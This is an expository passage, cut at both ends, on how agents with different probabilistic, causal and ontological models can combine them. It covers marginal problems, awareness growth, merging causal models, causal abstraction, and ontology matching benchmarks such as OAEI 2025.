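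The keepers' models can be impossible to join even if no keeper is certain. On any night, at most two of the three pairs can differ, so in a joint model the three probabilities of differing can add up to at most 2. If each keeper puts the probability at 0.9, they add up to 2.7. Someone could profit from this by selling each keeper a ticket that pays one euro if that keeper's gates differ. At 90 cents each, the tickets would seem fair to the keepers, but the seller would collect €2.70 and never pay out more than €2. *Functional Analysis* (2021) gives an exact test, known as Kellerer's criterion, for whether a joint distribution exists. When there are finitely many outcomes, the criterion is that a joint model exists exactly when nobody can guarantee a profit by combining bets that each seem fair to the agent who takes them.

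The keepers could not have arrived at these models if they had all watched the same nights and recorded them correctly, because a full log of the three gates would give a joint distribution. So when models agree in pairs but not all together, the agents should suspect that they watched in different circumstances, that they mean different things by "open", or that one of them made a mistake. Rovai's building ontologies are a logical counterpart, since their mismatch over floors appeared only when a third was added. Quantum physics is an exception. Physicists can't make certain measurements together, and the distributions they get by making them in pairs may have no joint distribution even though nobody has made an error. Atserias and Kolaitis compare such cases to Escher's *Waterfall*, in which each part looks fine but the whole could not exist.

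The Soviet mathematician N. N. Vorob'ev worked out when agreement between pairs is enough. According to *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021), he stated the theorem in 1959 and published a proof in 1962. The condition is that the overlaps between the agents' variables are acyclic. This means we can order the agents so that all the variables each agent shares with earlier agents belong to a single one of those earlier agents. Two agents always satisfy this condition. So does a chain in which Ana shares floods with Ben, and Ben shares closures with a third agent who models traffic jams. Adding Cleo to Ana and Ben breaks the condition because she shares rain with Ana and closures with Ben, and neither of them has both.

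*Indistinguishability of causal relations from limited marginals* (2016) proves that acyclic overlaps are sufficient by adding agents to the joint model one at a time, in an order where a single earlier agent has all the variables the new agent shares with the joint model. The new agent agrees with that earlier agent about the shared variables. Since the joint model preserves the earlier agent's model, the new agent also agrees with the joint model about them, and we can apply the product rule again.

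Acyclic overlaps are also necessary for pairwise agreement to guarantee a joint model. For every cyclic pattern, Atserias and Kolaitis construct distributions that agree pairwise but have no joint distribution. For example, going once round a loop of yes-or-no variables returns to the starting value, so the value must change an even number of times. If the agents are sure that an odd number of neighbouring pairs differ and the rest match, as with the three differing pairs in the sluice gate example, no joint model exists.

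A cyclic pattern doesn't always prevent the agents from sharing a model. If Cleo had put the probability of rain with a closure at 0.18, all three could have shared one, and her data would have narrowed the range that Ana and Ben left open. The agents can also remove the cycles by adding a hub, an agent whose model covers every variable that any two of them share. Each of the others then needs to agree only with the hub. But the hub must know how all the shared variables vary together, and perhaps nobody has observed that.

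When the overlaps are cyclic and there is no hub, even finding out whether a joint model exists can be hard. The direct method treats the probability of each combination of values as an unknown and solves the resulting equations. With thirty yes-or-no variables, there are more than a billion unknowns. If the thirty variables instead form a chain, the agents can store the product model as 29 tables of four numbers each.

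The marginal problem is NP-hard in general, which we can show by turning a colouring puzzle into a marginal problem. In the puzzle, we are given some points, with lines joining some of them, and must colour each point red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Make each point a variable whose value is its colour, and make each line an agent who gives probability 1/6 to each of the six ways to colour its two ends differently. All the agents agree that each colour has probability 1/3 at each point. If they have a joint model, any outcome with positive probability under it solves the puzzle. Conversely, if the puzzle has a solution, randomly permuting its three colours gives a joint model. A method that solved every marginal problem in polynomial time would therefore do the same for every such puzzle, and hence for every problem in NP, and nobody knows whether such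 a method exists.

### When an agent gains a new concept

Adopting a joint model gives Ana a new concept, that of a closed bridge. Economists and philosophers call this awareness growth, and they disagree about how it should affect her existing probabilities.

The discovery of a new concept is usually classed as either refinement or expansion. In refinement, the new concept splits the old possibilities into finer ones. For example, Ana might divide rainy nights with a flood into those when the bridge is open and those when it is closed. In expansion, the agent discovers a possibility outside all the old ones. For example, Ana might attribute 90% of floods to heavy rain and 10% to snowmelt, then learn from Ben that a burst water main can also flood the town.

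*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes that, for both kinds, the agent should keep the relative odds of the events she already knew about. She does the reverse of ordinary updating, adding possibilities and scaling down the probabilities of the old ones by a common factor. If Ana decides that burst mains cause 20% of floods, she should lower rain from 90% to 72% and snowmelt from 10% to 8%, which keeps their odds at nine to one. If she later rules out a burst main for a particular flood, ordinary updating will return the probabilities for that flood to 90% and 10%.

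For refinement, the rule amounts to the test of extension used so far. Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that the old distribution is then the marginal of the new one. For expansion, the rule is weaker. Ana's probability for rain has fallen from 90% to 72%, so her new model doesn't strictly extend her old one, but conditioning it on no burst main gives her old probabilities.

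Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility before and after the discovery, and that the discovery doesn't change how she ranks lotteries with known odds. They also assume that it doesn't change her preference between two options that differ only in what they pay under the old possibilities. If Ana preferred a bet on rain to a bet on snowmelt, she should still prefer it after discovering that a main could burst, provided both bets pay the same if one does.

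The rule doesn't determine what probability Ana should give a burst main. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesianism doesn't determine an agent's starting prior either. Choosing the probability is easier for an agent who joins models with another than for one who thinks of a new possibility alone, because the other agent may have data. Ben can look up how many of the floods in his log came from burst mains.

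*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) gives two cases that are a serious problem for the rule. In the first, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room in his landlord's flat, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You assign a probability of 0.5 each to Bob and the landlord. Since Bob is the only tenant you know of, your probability that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If "Bob" and "a tenant" must stay equally probable, the other tenant gets a probability of zero. The sensible response is to keep Bob and the landlord equal, for example at 0.4 each, and let the probability of a tenant rise to 0.6.

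In the second case, you are about to see the toss of a fair coin and believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that on some coins it shows Stonehenge instead. You should keep heads and tails at 0.5 each and take the probability of Stonehenge from the probability you gave to the lion. The two cases have the same old probabilities and the same logical relations between the old and new possibilities, but the right answers differ. No rule that uses only those probabilities and relations can get both cases right.

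Suppose Ana has always assumed that all floods come from the river, so she gives a flood and a river flood the same probability, 0.2. Ben then tells her that blocked drains can also cause floods. If her figure came from residents' reports of water in the streets, she should keep 0.2 as the probability of a flood and lower the probability of a river flood. If it came from her river gauge, she should keep 0.2 as the probability of a river flood and raise the probability of a flood. To decide, she needs to know which event her evidence was about, which she can't work out from her probabilities alone.

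Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, object to the rule for a different reason: a new concept can change how likely old possibilities are relative to each other. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they might be planning your surprise party. This possibility, which you had not considered, makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship.

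Another of their examples involves pure refinement, so it is a problem for the strict test of extension too. You are wondering whether the cinema will show a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. Then you realize that the language could be easy or difficult. You think the owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language. You associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely. Something similar could happen to Ana. When she hears about the concept of bridge closures, she remembers several nights when police turned her back at the bridge although her gauge showed nothing unusual. She begins to doubt the gauge, even though she has received none of Ben's data, because the new concept lets her treat her own memories as evidence.

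A defender of the rule can answer that such cases involve two steps. First the agent's awareness grows while the old odds stay the same, and then she learns something in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial because nothing seems to prompt the second step. Their objection is stronger against a lone thinker than against Ana, whose second step draws on memories she can name. Separating the steps helps agents who are joining models distinguish changes caused by evidence from changes caused by careless joining. But it doesn't solve the problem that Mahtani's cases pose for the rule, because if the other tenant starts with a probability of zero, ordinary updating can never raise that probability.

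Steele and Stefánsson have also suggested limiting the rule to pairs of old possibilities that the new one has no bearing on. Mahtani shows that this works for the singer example but not the coin example. Stonehenge is incompatible with both heads and the lion, so the limited rule keeps those two equally probable. If Stonehenge gets 0.2, heads and the lion get 0.4 each, which gives a fair coin a 60% chance of landing tails.

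Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues that the agent must settle which of her old propositions are the same as which new ones before she extends her probabilities. A reformulated version of the rule can then handle cases like Mahtani's. This seems right, and it makes the problem one of finding correspondences. Before Ana can preserve her probability of a "flood", she has to decide whether her old word corresponds to "river flood" or to "flood of any kind" in the joint model.

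A different reply is that expansion never happens. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that an agent who hasn't covered every possibility should already have a catch-all, "something else", with its own probability. Someone who expects a wrapped book to be a novel or a collection of poems, and who has never heard of short stories, should still give some probability to its being neither. When they learn about short stories, they split "something else" into "short stories" and "something else still", and no other probability has to change.

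Critics object that an agent has no principled way to choose a probability for a possibility she can't describe. De Canson answers that many catch-alls are no harder to judge than ordinary propositions, and past surprises do often give some guidance. If Ana couldn't identify the cause of one in twenty of her floods, 5% is a sensible starting probability for "other causes". She can then add Ben's burst mains without changing her probabilities for rain and snowmelt, provided that burst mains cause no more than 5% of floods. If she learns from Ben's log that they cause 20%, her old probabilities were wrong and she will have to revise them.

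## When can two causal models be combined?

Ana and Ben's plan depends on what will happen if they act, which even a complete joint distribution doesn't always determine. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between observing, acting, and imagining what would have happened otherwise.

Suppose the river has a sluice gate. In 100 nights there are 20 floods, and the gate is closed on 18 of those 20 nights but on only 8 of the other 80. So the river floods on 18 of the 26 nights when the gate is closed, or 69%. Two causal models fit these figures equally well. Each model is a set of structural equations. Each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of its direct causes, called its parents, and exogenous variables, which are factors the model doesn't explain.

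- **Keeper model.** The weather produces a flood on 20% of nights. The keeper closes the gate if there is a flood and opens it if there isn't, but makes a mistake on 10% of nights.
- **Backwater model.** The keeper closes the gate on 26% of nights, for reasons unrelated to the river. A closed gate backs up the water and causes a flood 69% of the time. With the gate open, the chance of a flood is about 3%.

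An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. If Ana orders the gate closed tonight, the equation for the gate becomes "closed". In the keeper model, the chance of a flood stays at 20%, because the gate only responds to floods. In the backwater model, the chance rises to 69%. More records of ordinary nights can't show which model is right, but closing the gate on nights chosen by coin toss would. A causal model thus predicts the effects of interventions, which its joint distribution alone doesn't determine, and a joint model that extends Ana's must preserve those predictions too.

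### Testing whether two models fit together

Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020), in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, consider a policymaker who has several experts' causal models but not the data behind them. Their test looks at each variable that two models share, and asks whether one model has at least as much information about its causes as the other. For Ana's model to "dominate" Ben's with respect to floods, it must meet three conditions:

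1. Trace the causes of a flood backwards in Ana's model, stopping on each path at the first variable that Ben also has. The stopping points must be exactly the parents of "flood" in Ben's model.
2. Every exogenous influence on floods in Ana's model must pass through one of those parents.
3. If we set all the other shared variables to the same values in both models, both must give the same answer about whether there is a flood, whichever values we choose.

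Two causal models are compatible if, for each shared variable, one model dominates the other. The dominant model can differ from variable to variable. The merged model takes each shared variable's equation from the model that dominates for that variable, and every other equation from the only model that has it.

Suppose both agents treat the weather as exogenous. In Ana's model, weather determines rain and rain determines floods. In Ben's, weather determines floods directly, and floods close the bridge. If we trace back from "flood" in Ana's model, we pass rain, which isn't in Ben's model, and stop at weather, the only parent of "flood" in his. Weather is also the only exogenous influence, so the second condition holds. The third holds if Ana and Ben agree about which weather produces a flood. The models are then compatible, and the merged model runs from weather to rain to floods to bridge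 closures.

Alrajeh and colleagues prove that merging compatible models never creates a circle of causes. Merging also preserves everything each expert claimed about their own variables, including the effects of interventions, so Alrajeh and colleagues describe the merged model as essentially a conservative extension. The experts can also use it to answer new questions, such as what would happen if engineers raised the river wall while police held the bridge open.

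Their example of an incompatible pair comes from Bradley, Dietrich and List, and concerns famine. Two experts agree that rainfall affects the harvest and the harvest affects famine. The first thinks political conflict causes famine only by damaging the harvest, while the second thinks it causes famine directly, without affecting the harvest. Both models contain all four variables, so tracing back from famine stops after one step, at the harvest in the first model and at the harvest and conflict in the second. Neither model therefore dominates. If an aid agency secures the food supply and then negotiates a ceasefire, the ceasefire can't affect famine in the first model. In the second, it does for at least one level of harvest, so no joint model can preserve both claims.

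The second condition is often too strict. Suppose Ana adds the sluice gate to her model, and the keeper's decisions are exogenous. Those decisions affect floods, but not through the weather, so the test fails. Ben would see the same weather sometimes produce a flood and sometimes not, for no visible reason. Alrajeh and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which only one of two experts on domestic violence had included arrest policy. They suggest that the other expert may have worked where the policy never varied. They therefore test compatibility relative to a default. If Ben's whole log comes from nights when the gate was open, the agents can merge their models, and the merged model preserves Ben's claims as long as the gate stays open.

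If some experts remain incompatible, the policymaker can assign probabilities to the possible combinations. In the famine example, a third expert agrees with the direct effect of conflict and adds that government corruption causes conflict. The policymaker's confidence in the three experts is 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. Alrajeh and colleagues treat the experts' chances of being right as independent. They discard the combinations in which incompatible experts are both right, and the one in which every expert is wrong, then rescale the rest. The indirect model gets 14%, and models with a direct effect get 86%. Independence is a strong assumption here, because if the two experts who agree learned about famine from the same reports, the calculation counts those reports twice.

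### Experts who considered different causes

The original test treats a missing arrow in a causal graph as a claim that one thing does not directly affect another, even though the expert may never have checked. *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2020) gives the example of two chemists who study a reaction between two substances. The reaction specialist has found that the reaction needs 9 units of the substances in total when the temperature is freezing, 5 when it is cool and 4 when it is hot. The production specialist, who studies how one of the substances forms, has found that freezing adds 2 units of that substance, but assumes that the reaction needs 5 units whatever the temperature. Each model includes an effect of temperature that the other lacks, so the test rejects the pair.

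Friedenberg and Halpern add a record of which possible causes each expert considered for each variable. One expert's model "can explain" another's account of a variable if it meets three conditions. Both models must allow the variable the same values. The first expert must have considered every cause that the second did. And for any setting of those causes, the second model's result must also be possible in the first model, for some values of the remaining factors. The reaction specialist's model can explain the production specialist's threshold of 5, because that is the right threshold in a cool laboratory. The merged model therefore takes the reaction's equation from the reaction specialist and the substance's equation from the production specialist.

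This merger doesn't extend both models, because with 6 units at freezing temperature, the production specialist's model predicts a reaction and the merged model doesn't. She never examined how temperature affects the reaction, so she has good reason to accept the correction, but only if the record of what each expert considered is accurate.

Checking one variable at a time can also miss a conflict. In an everyday version of one of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, one expert's model has an alarm that sounds when exactly one of two sensors is wet. A second expert's model includes the alarm but not its causes, and has a single pipe that wets either both sensors or neither. Each variable passes the test, but the alarm can never sound in the merged model, though it can in the second expert's. Friedenberg and Halpern classify such pairs of models as incompatible and recommend more experiments.

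Both tests can require a lot of computation. If each equation comes as a complete table of inputs and outputs, Alrajeh and colleagues' test takes polynomial time, but each extra yes-or-no input doubles the size of a table. If the equations are compact formulas, the test is co-NP-hard. Suppose Ana gives a long logical formula for when the alarm sounds, and in Ben's equation it always sounds. The two agree only if Ana's formula is true for every combination of inputs, and no known method can always check this quickly. Deciding whether one model can explain another is Π₂ᴾ-complete, which researchers believe is even harder, because for every setting of some variables we must look for a suitable setting of the others. Friedenberg and Halpern expect the computation to be feasible in practice, since scientific models often have few variables.

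### What another agent's data can rule out

So far we have assumed that each agent has a single causal model. But an agent's data often fit many models, even if the agent has run experiments. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022) show in *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* that a second dataset about different variables can rule out some of them.

Their worked example can be adapted to the river. Suppose Ben sets the sluice gate by coin toss each night in the wet season, and finds that it floods on half the nights when the gate is open and half the nights when it is closed. The gate may have no effect, or it may determine the outcome every night, if half the nights flood only when the gate is closed and the other half only when it is open. Ben can't tell these apart by collecting more data, since nobody can observe the same night with the gate both open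 and closed. The difference matters for planning, because if the gate determines the outcome, a keeper who learned to recognise the two kinds of night could prevent every flood.

Ana has no data on the gate. Her records show heavy rain on 60 nights in 100 and floods only on those nights. We assume that rain and the gate are independent and have no hidden common causes with floods. Then the 40 nights without heavy rain would have no flood whether the gate was open or closed. Ben's experiment implies that 50 nights in 100 would have a flood if the gate were always closed, and 50 if it were always open. All of these floods must fall on the 60 rainy nights, so 10 rainy nights would have no flood with the gate closed, and 10 would have none with it open. These two groups of 10 may overlap, so the gate's position changes the outcome on at most 20 nights, and at least 40 nights would have a flood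 either way.

The two datasets agree about how often it floods, so they can easily be joined as probability distributions. Together they conflict with some of Ben's causal models only because a single causal model must account for both. Gresele and colleagues conclude that data on new variables can refute a causal model that more data on the old variables could not.

Gresele and colleagues prove that, with yes-or-no variables and two independent causes, the second dataset can lower the maximum possible influence of a cause but can't raise the minimum. Ana's records could therefore never raise the minimum influence of the gate above what Ben's data already imply. In simulations with 1,000 random cases, the second dataset narrowed the range of possible models at least 30% of the time, sometimes by more than half. The method also requires the agents to know the causal graph, and the computation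 it needs grows very quickly with the number of causes. There are 16 ways for a yes-or-no outcome to depend on two yes-or-no causes, and more than four billion ways for it to depend on five.

### When a coarse model is faithful to a fine one

Alrajeh and colleagues assume that experts who use the same variable name mean the same thing by it. Agents may instead describe the same thing at different levels of detail. Ana might model the water level at forty points along the river while Ben has one variable for the average level. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, define when a coarse causal model is consistent with a fine one. We need a rule that summarises each fine state as a coarse state, and another that translates each permitted fine intervention into a coarse one. *The coarse model is faithful if intervening and then summarising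 gives the same result as summarising and then intervening.*

To check whether a coarse causal model agrees with a fine one, we first carry out an intervention in the fine model and summarise the resulting distribution. We then translate the intervention, carry it out in the coarse model, and compare the two distributions. They must match for every permitted intervention.

Total cholesterol fails the test. Researchers once treated it as a cause of heart disease, but experiments that changed it through diet gave conflicting results. Rubenstein and colleagues attribute the conflict to the two kinds of cholesterol that make up the total. On the consensus view they report, LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it. A diet that adds LDL and a diet that adds the same amount of HDL therefore have opposite effects on the heart, but both translate to "raise total cholesterol" in the coarse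 model, so any effect the model assigns to raising the total will be wrong for at least one of the diets.

Summaries can work when the details they discard make no difference to the outcome. Rubenstein and colleagues prove this for averages in linear models, if each fine-grained cause has the same total effect on the fine-grained outcomes. Ben could safely use the average release from several sluices if a litre from any of them raised the town's water levels by the same total amount and every permitted intervention set all the sluices at once.

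Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that this definition is too permissive. If the only permitted intervention is to do nothing, and each model assigns probability 1 to a single state, two unrelated models can count as faithful summaries of each other. Beckers and Halpern therefore require the match to hold for every distribution over the fine model's exogenous variables, and they derive the translation of interventions from the summary of states. In their strictest version, constructive abstraction, each coarse variable summarises a separate group of fine variables. For example, a model of 99 voters might become a model of three groups' vote totals. A campaign could use the coarse model to predict the effect of an advertisement or of changing a whole group's votes, but not the effect of changing one voter's vote. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) handles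 cases with no exact match by allowing a measured amount of error.

If Ben's model is a faithful summary of Ana's, hers can serve as the joint model, and Ben can use the summary to translate it into his own terms. More often, each agent has more detail about its own part of the world. Schooltink and Zennaro address this case by mapping several detailed models into parts of one coarser model. In their example, one research team has modelled hunting, deer, squirrels and berry bushes, and another has modelled wolves, eagles, red deer, fallow deer and squirrels. The teams can't match "deer" with either species, but they can map both species to "deer" in a coarse model of the whole ecosystem. Schooltink and Zennaro also use such mappings to merge datasets recorded at different levels of detail. The coarse model can't be used to answer questions about one species, so each team still needs its own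 model for those.

Someone still has to find the mapping. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) describes several recent methods that learn one but need data or information about distributions at both levels. Ana and Ben could supply this, since each has records at one level. Another method it discusses assumes that the equations are linear and that each fine variable belongs to only one coarse factor, which is harder for Ana and Ben to satisfy. A reading from Ana's rain gauge might bear on both "flood" and "poor visibility" in Ben's model, in which case no such grouping would be right.

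## How do agents find out which of their terms correspond?

Ana and Ben can't test a joint model until they know which of their terms correspond. Computer scientists call finding these correspondences ontology matching, and the result an ontology alignment. With twenty terms each, the agents could compare every pair, but larger ontologies need software that selects which pairs to compare. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues, 2026) matches an anatomy ontology with 79,049 entities to a part of SNOMED CT with 122,521, which makes almost ten billion possible pairs.

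### From names to an alignment

Matching software usually starts by comparing names. Ana's "river gauge" and Ben's "river level gauge" share two of their three distinct words, so one common measure gives them a similarity of 2/3. Other measures compare letters, which helps with spelling variants. Neither would connect "flood" with "inundation", so many programs also use synonym lists or embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a piece of text, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers.

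The software can then look at how each term fits into its ontology. Two terms are more likely to match if they fall under the same broader term, have the same properties, or have the same instances, as when Ana's and Ben's gauges stand at the same three places on the river. In *Open Ontologies*, Rovai (2026) adds up six measures of similarity, giving the largest weight, 0.25, to names and a weight of 0.15 to shared instances. *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025*, by Qiang, Wang and Taylor, describes a program that ranks the candidates separately by name, description and structure, then combines the three rankings. This penalizes a term with no recorded structure less than averaging its scores would. A language model then checks the leading candidates.

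Comparing terms usually produces far too many candidate pairs. An early version of Rovai's program proposed 12,557 correspondences between two anatomy ontologies, about 10% of them correct. Programs therefore discard pairs that score below a threshold, and many also allow each term only one match. Rovai's program keeps only the best-scoring match for each term, a step he calls stable matching.

The next step is to merge the two ontologies, treat the correspondences as axioms, and run a reasoner, a program that works out what the axioms entail. The reasoner checks for classes that can no longer have any members and for new subclass relations between two classes of the same ontology. New subclass relations are the most common sign that the merger is not a conservative extension. If the reasoner finds a problem, the usual repair is to delete as few correspondences as possible to fix it. A less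 drastic repair is to weaken "equal" to "narrower" or "broader". Full reasoning can be slow, so LogMap, a matching system in use since 2011, makes its repairs using a simplified version of the logic and can miss problems.

### Scoring an alignment

Researchers score an alignment by comparing it with a reference alignment, usually one that experts have made or checked. Precision is the share of the system's correspondences that are in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference that the system found. The F-measure combines the two:

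F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose experts list ten correspondences between Ana's and Ben's ontologies, and a program proposes eight, six of which are on the list. Its precision is 6/8 = 0.75, its recall is 6/10 = 0.60, and its F-measure is (2 × 0.75 × 0.60)/(0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67.

Raising the threshold usually improves precision and reduces recall. When Rovai raised it from 0.70 to 0.85 on the anatomy ontologies, precision rose from 0.64 to 0.98 and recall fell from 0.81 to 0.69. The F-measure gives precision and recall equal weight, but Ana and Ben probably shouldn't weight them equally, because a false correspondence corrupts the data they pool, while a missed one leaves them with one term they can't translate.

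### What the best systems achieve

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has compared matching systems on common test cases since 2004. Its 2025 campaign had 20 participating systems and 12 tracks (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025*). In the anatomy track, systems match 2,744 classes of mouse anatomy with 3,304 classes of human anatomy. The conference track uses seven small ontologies about organising academic conferences, which give 21 pairs to match.

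The table gives the F-measures of the seven systems that entered both tracks, and of a program that matches only identical names. The last two columns give the number of problems each system's alignments caused on the conference track. A consistency violation is a class that can't have any members after the merger, and a conservativity violation is a new relation between two concepts of the same ontology.

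| System | Anatomy F | Conference F | Consistency violations | Conservativity violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcha | 0.941 | 0.63 | 115 | 90 |
| Agent-OM | 0.920 | 0.61 | 136 | 101 |
| ALIN | 0.912 | 0.65 | 107 | 111 |
| MDMapper | 0.889 | 0.58 | 39 | 81 |
| LogMap | 0.881 | 0.64 | 0 | 21 |
| LogMapLt | 0.828 | 0.56 | 18 | 97 |
| LSMatch | 0.761 | 0.55 | 0 | 2 |
| Identical names only | 0.766 | 0.53 | – | – |

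Anatomy terms are fairly easy to match because biologists use much the same words for mice and people. Matching identical names finds 62% of the reference alignment with almost no mistakes. The conference ontologies share less vocabulary, and the best system scored only 0.09 more than a program that compares spellings. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues write that existing methods for matching classes and properties have reached a plateau.

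An alignment with a high F-measure can still be unsafe to use. Matcha came first on anatomy, but only LogMap and three of its variants produced anatomy alignments in which every class could have members. On the conference track, several alignments implied that every invited speaker is the author of a paper, which is often false. Others implied that every invited speaker is a conference participant, which seems true even though the original ontology did not entail it. OAEI notes that some of these new claims, called conservativity violations, may be correct, so the agents should check them before rejecting an alignment.

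Agent-OM, which relies on a language model, came second on anatomy and fourth on conference, and it had the most consistency violations. These results are weak evidence of what language models can do now, because Agent-OM used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. OAEI also notes that the developers of Agent-OM and two other newcomers supplied their own anatomy alignments, whereas the organisers ran the other systems.

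Lushnei and colleagues use language models more sparingly. They match terms with LogMap and use a language model only to judge the pairs that LogMap marks as uncertain. On the anatomy ontologies there were 259 such pairs, 165 of them correct. LogMap by itself accepts them all. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given each term's name, synonyms and broader term, accepted 95% of the correct pairs and rejected 74% of the wrong ones. Over nine biomedical tasks, LogMap's average precision rose from 0.811 to 0.851, but its recall fell slightly, so the average F-measure rose only from 0.737 to 0.749. A simulated expert who is wrong 20% of the time improves LogMap's results by about as much. All the experiments together cost less than $50.

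The value of an expert's answers depends on how the system uses them. On the conference ontologies, ALIN asked a simulated expert 187 questions. When the expert was always right, ALIN's F-measure rose from 0.67 to 0.79. When the expert was wrong 20% of the time, its F-measure was 0.64, lower than with no expert. LogMap asked 82 questions, gained less from the perfect expert, and lost almost nothing when the expert made mistakes.

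Rovai's stable-matching program, which he has not yet entered in a campaign, scores 0.832 on anatomy. Eight of the 2025 entries scored higher, though few matched its precision of 0.96. Most of the improvement from an early score of 0.182 must come from two changes that made the program stricter about pairs with weak evidence. Rovai attributes all of it to stable matching, but the program still scores 0.728 without that step. On 15 of the 21 conference pairs, it scores 0.438, with a recall of only 0.32.

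With stable matching in place, changing the weights of the six measures made almost no difference on anatomy, because most pairs of classes had no structural information to compare and only their names counted. LogMap also depended on names when Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues tested it on records linking drugs, genes and symptoms. It matched no records that lacked names, and when the records had names, changing the drugs and genes in them didn't affect the matches. Such programs would readily match Ana's "flood" with Ben's, although the two agents mean different things by the word.

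### A false friend in two defence ontologies

Rovai's August 2026 study of the Information Exchange Standard and HQDM includes a mismatch of this kind. In the Information Exchange Standard, an "event" lasts for some time and has participants, as an arrest does. HQDM calls this an "activity" and uses "event" for an instant without participants, such as the moment when something begins or ends. When Rovai ran a 2021 release of LogMap on the two ontologies, it matched "event" with "event".

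LogMap proposed 24 correspondences, including only three of the ten class correspondences on an expert's list. Together, the 24 entailed that every HQDM activity is an HQDM event, which would mean that a year-long building project happens in an instant. The alignment was meant only to link the two ontologies, but it added a claim about HQDM's own concepts that HQDM does not contain. This is called a conservativity violation, and the merger produced 103 of them. It also left 87 more classes unable to have members.

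Rovai then gave a multiple-choice version of the task to two language models, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and the same model with extra training on the Information Exchange Standard. They got six and seven of the twelve questions right, and both wrongly matched "event" with "event". Extra training on one of the ontologies didn't prevent this mistake, though stronger models may well avoid it.

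Rovai's own method, orientation search, starts from the expert's list, so it has an easier task than LogMap did. The list pairs terms but doesn't specify whether they are equal or one is narrower. For each pair, the search first adds the claim that everything in the Information Exchange Standard's class is also in HQDM's class. If the reasoner finds that this leaves a class unable to have any members, or adds a subclass relation within either ontology, the search tries a broader HQDM class instead. It then tries to add the reverse claim, and if both claims pass, the two classes are equal.

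The search took about two minutes on a laptop and produced 21 one-way claims that caused no violations of either kind. Five pairs of classes were equal, including "event" and "activity", as were three pairs of relations. Four other pairs of classes passed in only one direction. For example, every "entity" in the Information Exchange Standard is an "individual" in HQDM, but in HQDM activities are also individuals. The reverse claim fails because it would make every arrest an entity, and the standard keeps events and entities separate.

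The last pair linked "event participant" to HQDM's "participant", which could not have members even before the merger. This pair alone accounted for all hundred classes that strict equalities had emptied. When the search replaced "participant" with the broader class "state", those classes could have members again.

Rovai also ran LogMap's repair on the expert's ten pairs of classes. The repaired pairs caused no violations either, but LogMap had weakened every equality to a one-way claim from HQDM to the Information Exchange Standard, so the five real equalities were lost. One of the remaining claims was that every HQDM individual is an entity, which would make activities entities too. The reasoner didn't flag this because the Information Exchange Standard has no axioms stating that two classes can't overlap. A reasoner can catch a false correspondence only if it implies something the ontologies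 rule out or a new claim about their own terms. If Ana's and Ben's ontologies contain few axioms, equating their two kinds of flood may pass every check.

Orientation search can also fail to find the right class. Rovai wanted to link the Information Exchange Standard to Basic Formal Ontology, which US and NATO defence data systems use. An "entity" in the Information Exchange Standard is a region of space and time, so the class that works is "history", meaning everything that ever happens to an object. Matching "entity" to "material entity", which looks like the obvious match, causes no trouble on its own but empties 101 classes once three other correspondences are in place. Weakening the match to a one-way claim still leaves 100 classes empty. The search would never have reached "history" because it is not a broader version of "material entity", so Rovai had to supply it by hand.

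### Working out meanings along the way

The methods so far need access to both ontologies. A person can't hand over a complete list of their concepts, and two agents that meet for one task may need only a few terms. Bailin and Truszkowski, in *Ontology negotiation between intelligent information agents*, proposed in 2002 that agents should settle meanings as the need arises. In their protocol, one agent sends another a request made up of keywords, and they proceed as follows:

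1. The receiver looks for each keyword in its own ontology. If a keyword is missing, it looks up synonyms in WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and asks the sender to confirm its interpretation.
2. If the interpretation is wrong, or the receiver can't find one, the sender clarifies by giving a synonym, some special cases, a slightly broader term or a formal definition.
3. The receiver sends back its results. If the sender can't see why one of them is relevant, it asks for an explanation.
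4. Either agent can add what it has learned to its own ontology, so that it won't have to ask again.

Bailin and Truszkowski demonstrated the protocol with agents for two scientific archives, NASA's Global Change Master Directory and an index of wind and sea data from the US agency NOAA. They acknowledged that, in the last step, a new definition may contradict one the agent already has, and that in a rich enough logic no program can detect every such contradiction. Their software stored the alternative meanings side by side, which avoids the contradiction but leaves the agent to work out which meaning applies.

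Agents can explain a word using other words only if they already share some of those words. If they share none, they can point to things they both know. *Establishing Shared Query Understanding in an Open Multi-Agent System* (Kondylidis, Tiddi and ten Teije, 2023) tested this with two programs, a Teacher that has a concept and a Student that must find everything the concept applies to. The Teacher gives examples, each made up of one thing that fits the concept and one that doesn't. The Student looks up both things in its own database. It adds a point to every property that only the fitting thing has, and subtracts a point from every property that both things have.

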